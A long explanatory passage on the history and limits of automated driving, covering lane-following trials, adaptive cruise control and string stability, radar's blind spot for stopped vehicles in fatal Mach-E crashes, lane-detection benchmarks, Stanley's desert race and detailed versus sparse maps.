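The American crossing that July was longer but automated less of the driving. Pomerleau and Jochem's team had equipped a 1990 Pontiac minivan with one computer, one colour camera and a gyroscope, in about four months and for under $20,000. RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent, while the researchers worked the pedals.

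In 1998 ARGO, a University of Parma Lancia with two cheap black-and-white cameras, toured the motorways of northern Italy for six days. It ran automatically for 94 percent of the trip of about 1,900 kilometres.

| Trial | Distance | Speed | Share automated | Conditions and human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba, 1977 | Test track | 30 km/h | – | Guard rails to follow, no traffic |
| VaMoRs, 1987 | Over 20 km | Up to 96 km/h | – | Unopened motorway, no traffic |
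| Paris, 1994 | Thousands of km | Up to 130 km/h | – | Ordinary motorway traffic; people intervened at times |
| Munich to Odense, 1995 | 1,700 km | Average 120 km/h | About 95% | Ordinary traffic; a person drove the rest |
| Pittsburgh to San Diego, 1995 | 2,849 miles | Motorway speeds | 98.2% of steering | People worked the pedals throughout and steered the rest |
| ARGO, 1998 | About 1,900 km | Average 90 km/h | 94% | Ordinary traffic; a person drove the rest |

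By 1998, three teams had come close to following lanes for whole journeys, with different methods and very different budgets. The minivan had one camera, while VITA-2 had 18. Their results were similar despite this difference, so lane following is probably fairly easy, at least on a marked motorway.

### What the percentages leave out

The 98.2 percent figure covers only steering. The researchers still worked the pedals, keeping a safe distance and deciding when to brake.

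The share of miles driven automatically also does not measure how often a person had to step in. The 52 miles that RALPH did not steer could have been one long stretch or about a hundred half-mile ones. VaMP's trip to Denmark is usually reported as averaging one intervention every 9 kilometres, or one every four and a half minutes at 120 kilometres an hour. ARGO's longest automatic stretch was about 55 kilometres, which took about 37 minutes at its average speed. All three cars needed a person awake and ready to take over, however high the percentage of automatic driving.

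The teams also chose where and when to drive. They covered nearly all the distance on motorways, where lanes are wide, bends are gentle and nobody crosses on foot. VaMoRs made its fast runs in spring and summer, and the minivan crossed America in late July. Even after Paris, Dickmanns judged that the system did not yet recognise other vehicles reliably enough in varied light and weather to be sold.

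The remaining miles were probably harder than average, because people take over where a system performs poorly. The 2015 crossing suggests what made them hard. The parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi with radar, cameras and laser sensors 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York. The car did 99 percent of the driving, and Durbin (2015) reports that drivers took control only in very tricky situations, such as construction zones. That share was less than one percentage point higher than in the crossing twenty years earlier, although the 2015 car handled much more of the task of driving. The percentage barely reflects that progress, and it doesn't show how much work was left in the last 1 percent.

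### Lane keeping in ordinary cars

The first products based on this research warned drivers and left the steering to them. Pomerleau suggested in his patent that RALPH's greatest short-term potential was in alerting drowsy or distracted drivers who drifted out of their lane. He attributed about 13,000 deaths a year on American highways to this type of accident. Carmakers also favoured assistance because, as Dickmanns notes, nobody had settled who would be liable when an autonomous car crashed. From 2000, buyers of Freightliner trucks could order a camera system that sounded a warning on the left or right when the truck strayed too far from the lane centre.

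Today's systems also steer. In 2025 and 2026, most lane keeping on sale was part of a Level 2 package that also controls the car's speed. Some of these systems let drivers take both hands off the wheel on some motorways, but drivers must still watch the road. Many now work in slow traffic too. *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, tested five cars whose systems could operate down to a complete stop. AAA staff drove each car for 342 miles on motorways, at times and on routes chosen for their congestion, and averaged about 21 miles an hour.

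These systems do in everyday traffic what VaMP did as a research vehicle, but they still need correcting. For *Active Driving Assistance* (2020), AAA tested an earlier group of five cars on a closed course and on public roads. According to Electronic Design's *AAA Testing Finds Level 2 ADAS Has “Some Type of Issue”*, the cars had a problem about once every eight miles over 4,000 miles of ordinary driving, and 73 percent of the problems involved lane keeping. The systems also often switched off with little notice, handing control back to the driver. The figures are six years old and newer systems may do better, but these were cars that people could buy, tested on the kind of road where lane following is easiest.

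Bends and hills cause some of the trouble. In 2018 IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, tested five production systems on three bends with radii between 1,300 and 2,000 feet. Each car made 18 runs. Only Tesla's Model 3 stayed in its lane every time. The Model S crossed the inside line once, and the other three cars did not steer enough to stay in lane consistently. On the tightest of these bends, with a radius of about 400 metres as in the pure-pursuit example, the front wheels need to turn by only about 0.4 degrees, which a steering motor can easily manage. More likely, the software underestimated the bend or the manufacturer had limited how hard the system could steer.

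Hills make a lane harder to follow by camera. The calculation that turns a pixel's height in the image into a distance assumes a flat road, so a slope ahead distorts the lane's apparent shape. Just before a crest, the road beyond is hidden, so the software has only a short piece of line from which to judge the next bend. Dickmanns' group was already working on this problem in the early 1990s by adding vertical curvature to its model of the road.

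Other vehicles can also hide the lines. When the vehicle in front does so, or at low speeds, some of the systems that IIHS tested could steer by following that vehicle instead. This works as long as it stays in the lane. If it drifts or takes an exit, its path no longer matches the lane, and the driver behind has to notice and steer.

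## How a car follows the car ahead

Lane following controls a car's steering but not its speed. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) does much of the accelerating and braking. The driver chooses a speed and a following distance. The system holds that speed while the lane ahead is clear, and slows behind a slower vehicle to keep the gap. Carmakers first sold it in Japan in 1995, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), and most models now offer it.

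### From radar echo to brake command

A radar behind the front bumper picks up echoes from vehicles, signs and guard rails. From each echo the software calculates a distance, a direction and a closing speed. To choose which vehicle to follow, it also needs data on where the lane goes. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the lane 100 metres ahead is 5 metres to one side of a straight line from the car, and 5 metres is more than a lane's width. Software that assumed a straight road could follow a car in the next lane.

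Once it has a target, the software calculates how hard to accelerate or brake. A common rule is:

acceleration = k₁(gap − d₀ − h·v) + k₂(v_lead − v)

The gap is the distance to the back of the vehicle ahead, v is the car's own speed and v_lead is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The system aims for a gap of d₀ at a standstill plus the time gap h multiplied by v, so the car stays further back the faster it goes. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system responds to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. A negative result means the car slows down.

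At 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), with h at 1.5 seconds and d₀ at 5 metres, the desired gap is 5 + 1.5 × 30, or 50 metres. Suppose k₁ is 0.05/s² and k₂ is 0.3/s. If the gap is 44 metres and the speeds match, the rule gives −0.3 m/s², which the car can achieve by easing off the throttle. If the gap is 50 metres but the vehicle ahead is 2 metres a second slower, the rule gives −0.6 m/s². If the gap is 60 metres and the vehicle ahead is 2 metres a second slower, the two terms are +0.5 and −0.6, which add up to −0.1 m/s², so the car starts to slow gently although it is further back than it needs to be.

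A second controller turns the requested acceleration into motor torque or brake pressure. Processing the radar signal and carrying out the command both take time. In *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) ran simulations based on measurements of real cars. They assumed that gathering and filtering the radar signal takes 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, and that the car's machinery takes another 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond. They limited braking to 5 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop.

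### Why so simple a rule is enough

The rule needs only two measurements of the vehicle ahead, its distance and its relative speed, and radar supplies both directly. The car measures its own speed from its wheels. The problem is one-dimensional, since the car can only move closer or fall back. Frequent correction keeps small errors small, as it does in steering. If the radar's distance reading is off by 2 metres, the requested acceleration is wrong by only 0.1 m/s².

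The driver ahead does the harder work of sensing, predicting and planning, so the following car doesn't have to interpret the scene. That driver stops for traffic lights, slows for bends and steers around obstacles such as a fallen ladder. If the following car keeps a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the moving car ahead is evidence that the road was passable about 1.5 seconds ago.

### When a small slowdown grows

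A system that follows one car well can still cause trouble in a long line of traffic. Suppose the first driver briefly slows by a few miles an hour. If each following car slows by a little less than the one ahead, the disturbance dies out, and engineers call the line string stable. If each slows by a little more, the line is string unstable, and drivers far enough back may have to stop for no visible reason.

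Whether a slowdown grows as it passes from one car to the next depends largely on how the follower's response time compares with its time gap. Suppose the leader drops from 50 to 44 miles an hour, a loss of 2.7 metres a second. A follower with a 1.5-second time gap needs 4 metres less space at the new speed. If it copies the change one second late, it closes up by 2.7 metres and still has more space than it needs. If it copies the change two seconds late, it closes up by 5.4 metres and must drive more slowly than the leader for a while to recover the difference, so the next car faces a bigger slowdown.

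The stability condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give for car-following rules without delays works out, for the rule above, as:

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

If h is zero, the car keeps the same distance at every speed, and no choice of constants satisfies the condition. Research in the mid-1990s ruled out fixed spacing for this reason, unless cars also exchange data by radio, as the platoons of 1997 did. With the values used above, the left-hand side comes to about 1.0, so the system is unstable. An engineer could fix that by raising k₂ to 0.65, but the car would then react twice as sharply to every fluctuation in the measured speed. Lengthening the time gap to about 2.75 seconds would also work, but at 30 metres a second the car would then leave a gap of nearly 90 metres, and other drivers would readily move into it. International standards recommend time gaps between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds. Korbmacher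 and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have favoured comfort and smoothness over stability.

### Road tests of commercial systems

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car changed speed in set steps, and the test car followed under adaptive cruise control. Manufacturers keep their control software secret, so the researchers recorded each car's speed and gap, then found the values of k₁, k₂, h, d₀ and a sensor delay that best reproduced the recordings. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance. Even without the delay, which worsens the instability, the fitted values put the left-hand side of the condition above between about 0.3 and 0.9, far below the required 2.

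They then drove seven identical cars in a line behind a computer-controlled lead car. The leader slowed quickly from a steady 50 miles an hour to 44. Each car braked more than the one in front, and the last fell below 25 miles an hour, the minimum for its system, which switched off and handed control to the driver. The drop in speed grew from 6 miles an hour to 25, an average increase of about 23 percent from car to car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 miles an hour, so it understated the instability.

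European tests gave a similar result. In 2019, researchers ran five expensive cars of four makes on a 5.7-kilometre road at a Swedish proving ground, according to *openACC* (2020), which describes a public database of such experiments. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) found that the cars in these tests took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, while the shortest following setting left only a little over one second between cars. Even slight changes in the road's slope set off instability.

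It is less clear whether people do better. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reanalysed data from the Swedish track and found that manual driving was string stable in 87.5 percent of its estimates, though the drivers were taking part in an organised test. In a Japanese experiment from 2008, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstruction. Gunter and colleagues left open the possibility that commercial systems still amplify disturbances less than ordinary drivers do.

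Cars have changed since 2018, but not always for the better. In November 2023 Donà and colleagues drove three cars with advanced driver assistance about 3,000 kilometres in Germany. One could not hold a constant speed even when the car ahead did. Its speed rose and fell by about 0.9 metres a second every 27 seconds, and the car behind it amplified the oscillation. The oscillating car itself used only about 1 percent more fuel. In a simulated line of 20 vehicles, a leader with the same oscillation more than doubled the average strength of acceleration and braking.

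Electric cars seem to follow more smoothly, because their motors respond immediately and can slow the car as well as drive it. In *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026), Geffen, Shang and colleagues compared 269 recordings of electric cars following another vehicle with 57 of combustion cars, all under adaptive cruise control. The electric cars had over 85 percent fewer critical safety events. But an electric motor doesn't guarantee string stability. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found that a 2015 luxury electric car failed the test, although it damped some disturbances. In September 2026, *SSP-DMGTimeNet*, a paper on predicting the movement of lines of vehicles, still described commercial systems as not necessarily string stable.

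Cars that share their speed and braking by radio have stayed stable in tests with time gaps as short as 0.6 seconds, but few cars can do this. Another approach is to use radar to follow more than one vehicle ahead. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* examines this approach in commercial cars. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) reduced stop-and-go waves in dense traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville with only one specially controlled car in one of the four lanes.

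String instability wastes fuel and makes jams worse. It seldom endangers the car that causes it, because each driver is still following a moving vehicle, but a stationary vehicle ahead is much more dangerous.

### Why a stopped car can go unnoticed

If a car is travelling at 30 metres a second and its radar detects an object closing at the same speed, the object is stationary. But almost everything beside and above a road is stationary too. An overpass 5 metres above the radar and 150 metres away is less than two degrees above the horizontal, and a sign beside the lane can be even closer to straight ahead. Most early radars could not reliably distinguish either from a car stopped in the lane.

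Without a filter, false alarms would be frequent. Suppose a car passes two signs or bridges every mile and mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a stopped vehicle. It will brake needlessly about once every 5,000 miles, perhaps with a truck close behind. Engineers therefore designed early systems to discount echoes from anything the radar had not detected moving. A car that slows to a halt while the radar is tracking it remains a target, so the filter does little harm in a queue. The filter fails when the radar first detects a vehicle that has already stopped, such as a broken-down car, the last car in a traffic jam or a parked fire engine.

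This omission is serious because of the distance a car needs to stop. Stopping from speed v at a steady deceleration a takes a distance of v² / 2a. From 30 metres a second, gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 150 metres, and hard braking at 8 m/s² takes about 56. Each second of delay adds another 30 metres. A 50-metre gap is enough behind a moving car because that car also needs room to stop. To brake gently for a stationary car, the system has to recognise it from 150 metres away, three times as far.

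Some recent cars still have a version of the filter. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, examines two crashes of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 miles an hour, it would not slow for vehicles that the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told investigators it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs, overpasses and bridge supports. The owner's manual did not mention the limit. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, puts the threshold at 62 miles an hour and records a trend of complaints that the system had failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles. Ford's reasoning is understandable, since a faster car must identify objects further away, where sensor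 readings are least certain, but the design removes the response at the speeds where a driver has least time to make up for it.

In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford Mach-E that was steering and controlling its own speed hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 miles an hour, killing the Honda's driver. A car at that speed can stop with gentle braking in about 610 feet, and the line of sight to the Honda was clear from 1,300 feet away, but neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's driver, who was responsible for watching the road, had been looking mostly at the navigation screen.

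### When the car ahead swerves or crashes

The vehicle ahead can also hide a stopped car. Suppose two vehicles are travelling 50 metres apart at 30 metres a second, and the one in front swerves round a stopped car with 30 metres to spare. Including the length of the front vehicle, the follower is then about 85 metres from the stopped car. If it brakes gently at once, it will still hit the car at nearly 20 metres a second. Hard braking takes 56 metres, which leaves just under a second for the system to recognise the obstacle and apply the brakes.

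Adaptive cruise control may accelerate towards a stationary vehicle after the car it was following leaves the lane. If the software ignores the stationary vehicle, it treats the lane as clear, and a car that was travelling below its set speed will speed up.

A similar crash happened in Philadelphia in March 2024, when another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72 miles an hour, killing both their drivers. A Hyundai ahead of it had just swerved around them. The Ford's records show a moving vehicle, probably the Hyundai, 2 seconds before the impact, and a stopped car only 0.4 seconds before it, 49 feet away. The NTSB could not establish when the Hyundai had changed lanes, so it did not determine how long the Hyundai had blocked the Ford's view. It found that the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone.

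If the driver ahead fails to swerve in time, hits something solid and stops almost instantly, a follower travelling at 30 m/s and 50 metres back will still hit that vehicle at about 10 m/s, even if it starts braking at 8 m/s² at the moment of impact. The follower also copies smaller errors, because its rule uses the leader's distance and speed but includes no test of whether that speed is sensible. If the leader takes an icy bend too fast, the follower will take it at the same speed a second and a half later, provided that speed is within the limit set by the follower's own driver.

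Vehicles that move into the gap cause more frequent but smaller failures. In the 2025 tests in congested Los Angeles traffic, AAA recorded an average of one inadequate response to a cut-in every 8.6 miles, and the driver intervened in 90 percent of these cases. In other situations, the cars failed to slow adequately every 39.7 miles. Cut-ins are difficult because the correct gap can disappear in a second. A good driver often anticipates one from a drifting wheel or a closing lane, but the rule above applies only once the software has selected the other car as its new target.

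### What automatic braking had changed by 2026

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes hard when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. It can respond to stationary vehicles, usually by combining radar with a camera that recognises the shape of a car. But a false alarm is worse when the response is an emergency stop, so the software requires stronger evidence before it brakes. In Philadelphia, the camera had detected no threat, and the late detection, probably from radar alone, did not meet the system's threshold for braking.

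For about a decade, safety organisations tested these systems mainly at low speeds. According to the NTSB, the American government's new-car ratings tested automatic braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 miles an hour. So did IIHS, until it published a tougher test at up to 43 miles an hour in April 2025. European tests went up to about 50. The Mach-E did well in all of them, but its results were little indication of how it would perform at 70. The latest European protocol, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2025), includes a test in which the vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal a second vehicle two or three seconds away. The second vehicle is moving, so the test doesn't cover the hardest case, in which it is stopped.

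An American standard issued in 2024 goes much further. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at any speed up to 62 miles an hour, including at night. Between 62 and about 90, they must brake, but the standard does not specify by how much. Braking can save lives even when a car cannot stop in time. The NTSB calculated that if a car could just stop in time from 62 miles an hour, the same car braking from 74 at the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39. Research the NTSB cites puts the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at 74 miles an hour and under 1 percent at 39.

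Newer sensors make that standard easier to meet. Some recent radars measure height accurately enough to separate a bridge from a car beneath it, and lidar maps an object's shape whether or not the object is moving. The Mach-E had only radar and cameras. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems of this kind to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

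## Roads without usable markings

A car can keep its distance from the vehicle ahead on an unmarked road, but a camera-based lane follower steers by the painted lines. Poor markings interfere with its steering in several ways.

Worn paint shortens the stretch of line that the software can use. If only the nearest 10 metres are visible and the software misplaces the far end by 2 centimetres, its estimate of the bend will be slightly wrong. Sideways distance on a bend grows with the square of the distance ahead, so the error reaches 18 centimetres at 30 metres and 72 centimetres at 60. Mud, leaves, snow or parked cars can hide the line completely.

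Conflicting markings can be worse than missing ones, because the software still finds lines to follow. After a road crew has moved the lanes, traces of an old line may reflect low sunlight more strongly than the new line. Both lines fit a smooth curve, so a good fit doesn't prove that the car is following the right one.

On a road with no lines, a car needs another way to decide where it may drive. The surface matters, because a car can drive on packed gravel but may sink into a soft verge. The edges matter too, and they are easy to detect at a kerb but much harder where asphalt crumbles into grass. Where a car may drive also depends on custom. On a country road 4.5 metres wide, two cars each 1.9 metres wide can pass with only 70 centimetres to spare in total, so drivers keep to the middle, slow down when they meet, and sometimes wait in a gateway. Drivers also know to stay off a lawn beside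 the road, even if it is firmer and flatter than the road.

### How common these roads are

In 2024, 30 percent of American public roads by length (1.21 million of 4.01 million miles) were unpaved, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Public Road Length* (2025). The share was 41 percent in rural areas and 54 percent for the smallest rural roads. The table does not cover markings, but many paved residential streets have none, so the share of roads without lines must be higher than 30 percent.

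Interstate highways, where lane following works best, make up only 1.2 percent of the total length of US roads, though they carry far more cars per mile than farm roads do. A taxi company can reasonably ignore most unpaved roads, but people who live on one need it for every trip.

### Lane detection when the lines are missing

Researchers often test lane-detection software on CULane, a set of 133,235 images taken from more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset and divided its test images into a normal class and eight difficult ones. In one of the difficult classes, "no line", the markings are not visible, so annotators drew the lanes where the surroundings suggested they should be.

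To score a result, the test draws the detected line and the annotator's line, each 30 pixels wide. They match if their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together. Two parallel lines therefore match if their centres are less than 10 pixels apart. For the earlier example camera, 10 pixels is 20 centimetres on the road 20 metres ahead.

Precision is the share of detected lines that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated lines that the software finds. The F1 score combines the two:

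F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the images contain 100 annotated lines and the software marks 80 lines, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 75 percent (60 of 80), recall is 60 percent (60 of 100) and F1 is about 67 percent. Software cannot get a high F1 by marking lines everywhere, which lowers precision, or by marking only the obvious ones, which lowers recall.

Pan and colleagues' own method passed information between neighbouring rows and columns of the image, so that the visible parts of a line helped the network locate the hidden parts. *DiffusionLane* (2025) and *GFSR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) give results for two of the best recent methods. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

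| Class | Pan and colleagues, 2017 | *DiffusionLane*, 2025 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Crowded | 69.7 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Night | 66.1 | 76.9 | 76.6 |
| Dazzling light | 58.5 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| Curve | 64.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| No line | 43.4 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| All images | 71.6 | 81.3 | 81.5 |

Between 2017 and 2026, the score for dazzling light rose by 17.5 points, while the score for missing lines rose by 12 and remained by far the lowest. Most of the gain on missing lines had come by 2022. CLRNet, a method from that year, scored 54.6 on "no line" in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where the best score is 56.8.

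The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that progress has slowed because tracing visible lines more accurately does little to help a network locate missing ones. Their network starts with 192 candidate lines, adjusts each one and keeps the most promising. Earlier networks ranked candidates by a confidence score for whether a lane existed, which was only loosely related to how well the candidate fitted the lane. Wang and colleagues trained their network to estimate the fit as well. Compared with the closest earlier method built on the same underlying network, this raised the score on curves by 3 points but lowered the "no line" score by almost 1 point.

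On this test, software that is nearly always right about painted lanes is often wrong when it has to infer them. But a "no line" score of 55 percent doesn't mean that a car would leave the road 45 percent of the time. Two people drawing the same invisible line could easily disagree by more than 10 pixels, so even a careful human might score well below 100 percent. The test also uses single images, whereas a moving car can combine many.

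Lane detectors can also perform poorly on unfamiliar roads with clear paint. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026) reports a test of CLRerNet, a successor to CLRNet. After training on TuSimple, a set of images with light traffic and clear markings, CLRerNet scored 96 percent on TuSimple's own test but 65 percent on a new set of roads. The paper's alternative scored 83 percent on the new roads but processed only 1.6 images a second, so a car at 30 metres a second would travel 19 metres between images. This rate is adequate for the driving advice the paper describes but too slow for steering.

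### Finding drivable ground: the desert races

A car can also drive without following lanes, by looking for ground it can safely cross. In March 2004 DARPA, the American defence research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose unmanned vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles started and none covered more than 5 percent of the course, as Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) recount in *Stanley*. In October 2005, 23 vehicles started a 132-mile course and five finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford University, won in just under seven hours, averaging 19 miles an hour.

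Two hours before the start, the organisers gave each team speed limits and 2,935 coordinates marking out the corridor they had to stay in, which was 3 to 30 metres wide. They also stopped any vehicle that another was about to overtake, so the cars did not have to deal with moving traffic. Each car still had to find firm, clear ground within the corridor for itself.

Five lasers on Stanley's roof, tilted down at different angles, scanned the ground as the car moved. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as blocked if two nearby readings differed too much in height. At first it wrongly marked 12.6 percent of drivable ground as blocked. An error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt was enough to cause a false alarm, because it shifted a reading 30 metres away by 26 centimetres, and the threshold for an obstacle was about 15.

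The team noticed that false height differences grew with the time between two readings, because the tilt error drifted. They made the software require stronger evidence when the readings were further apart in time. They then tuned the test on ground known to be drivable because a person had driven over it. False alarms fell to 0.002 percent.

The lasers could detect obstacles reliably only up to about 22 metres away, which was enough for 25 miles an hour, but the team thought Stanley would need to reach 35. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² on loose ground, it needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and 31 metres from 35. A camera could see further, but the colour of a desert road changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens, so the engineers could not specify in advance what the software should look for.

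They had the lasers supply the examples while the car was driving:

1. The software picked out a patch of ground, usually 10 to 20 metres ahead, that the lasers had found clear.
2. It calculated where that patch appeared in the camera image and grouped the patch's pixels into a few typical colours.
3. It compared these with the colours it had stored from earlier images. Similar colours adjusted the stored ones slightly, while a new colour got an entry of its own and could displace an old one.
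4. It marked every pixel close to a stored colour as drivable, provided the area connected to the original patch.
5. It converted the result into an overhead map that often reached 70 metres ahead.

When Stanley drove from a paved surface onto grass, the software learned the new colour in less than a second. Until then it classified the grass as undrivable, although the car could cross it safely, so the engineers did not use the camera for steering. If the camera software found no clear corridor for the next 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour, a speed at which the lasers were sufficient.

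The camera became less reliable with distance. On flat roads, it recognised 90 percent of the drivable ground 10 to 20 metres ahead but only 69 percent beyond 50 metres. On mountain roads, it recognised 55 percent beyond 50 metres. Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, concluded that Stanley could not have won without the camera. Thrun and colleagues, slightly more cautious, estimated that Stanley would have finished about 11 minutes later without it, possibly behind a car from Carnegie Mellon University.

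Stanley's software could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. Its map showed which ground was drivable but not where law or custom allowed a car to go, so on an ordinary road the same method would treat a smooth sidewalk, a driveway and the oncoming lane as equally good places to drive.

### Storing the lanes in a detailed map

Where markings are missing, a detailed map can show a car where the lanes are, but only if the car knows its position on the map almost exactly. Satellite positioning is not dependable enough for this. Even in open desert, Stanley's receiver reported errors of 60 centimetres or more for 4.7 percent of the race, and a car in a normal lane has only about 85 centimetres to spare on each side. A car can also track its position for a while by counting wheel turns and measuring its rotation, but errors build up. In one test without satellite signals, Stanley's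 position was wrong by 1.7 metres after 1.3 kilometres.

To make the map, a survey car drives along the road, scanning it with a lidar. Software merges the scans into a three-dimensional model, and people, often helped by software, add the lanes, kerbs, stop lines and signals.

When a driverless car later uses the road, it has to match its own readings to that model. According to *LIDAR data based Segmentation and Localization using Open Street Maps* (2022), the most common method uses random sampling. The software starts with a rough position and makes hundreds of random guesses near it. It calculates what the lidar should measure at each one. If the map puts a wall 8 metres to the right of the guessed position and the lidar measures 8.3 metres, the guess is 30 centimetres too far to the right.

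The software discards guesses that fit badly, copies those that fit well, and moves them all forward as the car moves. After several rounds the guesses cluster around one position. At the rate in Stanley's test, the car would drift only about 1.3 centimetres every 10 metres, so frequent matching easily keeps the error small. By 2010, Stanford researchers had reduced the error to around 10 centimetres on city streets. A car can match camera images in a similar way, using poles, kerbs and painted lines. Cameras are cheaper, but the results depend more on the light.

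Once the car has determined its position, it can get the lane's location from the map even if the paint is gone. The map also shows what the sensors cannot detect yet, such as a bend beyond a crest or a stop line behind a truck.

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving with Topometric Map* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes detailed maps as time-consuming and expensive to build and maintain, but companies rarely publish what they spend. Driving the roads is probably not the main expense, since 100 survey cars, each covering 200 miles a day, could cover every public road in the United States in about 200 days. But someone then has to check the labels and repeat the work whenever a road changes. Thousands of trips share that cost on a busy city street, where a taxi fleet can also look for changes as it works, while a farm road may carry only a few cars a day to share it.

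When a road no longer matches the car's stored map, a small change can be more dangerous than a large one. Suppose a city repaints a street and moves its lanes a metre to the left. The buildings and kerbs still match the map, so the car calculates its position correctly and with high confidence. But the stored lane is now wrong, and unless the software compares it with the new paint, the car will drive a metre out of place. After a larger change, such as the demolition of a row of buildings, the sensor readings no longer fit any position on the map well. This failure is safer because the software can measure the poor fit and slow or stop the car. Temporary closures are usually more like the repainted street, since they change where a car may drive but leave most of the surroundings in place.

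### Driving with a sparse map

People can drive on unfamiliar roads using a simple route map and their eyes. MapLite, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked in much the same way. MIT News' *Self-driving cars for country roads* describes the 2018 version, which researchers tested on unpaved roads in Devens, Massachusetts.

The car used satellite positioning only to find its rough location. Its software chose a goal within view along the route, then used lidar to find the edges of the road, assuming that the road was flatter than the ground beside it. It planned a path between the edges to the goal, and chose a new goal as the car advanced. The car needed no painted lines, but the assumption about flatness is less reliable where a road runs level with a field. The system was also not yet reliable enough for mountain roads.

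MapLite could detect the road more than 100 feet ahead. A car braking gently, at 3 m/s², can stop in that distance from about 30 miles an hour. That speed is sensible on a rough track but slow for many paved country roads.

The next version didn't use satellite positioning for navigation. Ort, Murthy and colleagues (2020), in *MapLite*, took their map from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. It stores roads as connected lines in approximate positions, with no lanes or kerbs. The software picked out the road surface in the sensor data, then shifted the stored lines until they lay along it. This corrected the position of junctions that were several metres off on the map, so the car could turn into the right road. The team tested it on more than 15 kilometres of road with over 100 junction crossings. Even with no failures, that would be too few crossings to rule out a failure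 rate of 3 percent.

Later systems learned more of the task from data. Xu and colleagues trained a network to produce a path directly from lidar readings and a rough map, and tested it on recordings from towns and the countryside. The network still performed well when they deliberately introduced errors into the map. *ALT-Pilot* (2023) used existing models trained on images and text to add landmarks with text descriptions to a sparse map. A full-size car then navigated by these landmarks without a detailed lidar map.

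*Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) describes a method that aligns the painted lanes in a camera image with the planned route. The software needs to find only some of the lanes, so gaps in the paint matter less. But its lane detector, CondLaneNet, scored only about 54 percent on CULane's "no line" images in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so the method suits partly marked roads better than unmarked ones.

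Commercial systems also differ in whether they rely on detailed maps. Waymo has mapped each city in detail before carrying passengers there. In 2025 Tesla was selling a camera-based system that worked without a detailed map on most public roads, but the owner had to supervise it at all times.

### Whether cars should depend on detailed maps

Supporters of detailed maps can point to driverless taxis that use them and carry passengers every day. Those taxis also have lidar, remote assistance and carefully chosen operating domains, so their success isn't due to maps alone. A map gives the car a second source of information. Suppose the car's sensors misjudge the lane once in 1,000 miles and the map is wrong about it equally often. If the two kinds of error were independent, they would coincide only about once in a million miles. When only one source was wrong, the car would detect the disagreement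 and slow down.

In practice, map and camera errors are correlated. When a road crew moves the lanes, the map becomes outdated, and the crew often leaves traces of old paint that confuse the camera. The two sources are then most likely to fail in the same place, and may both show the old lane.

This helps the case for driving without a detailed map. Supporters argue that because roads change, every car must recognise when its map is wrong and then drive safely using its sensors. If it can do that, they say, the map adds cost and restricts where the car can go. The argument is strong but incomplete, because noticing a conflict between the map and the sensors is easier than resolving it. A car that can only notice the conflict can still slow down, stop or ask for remote assistance.

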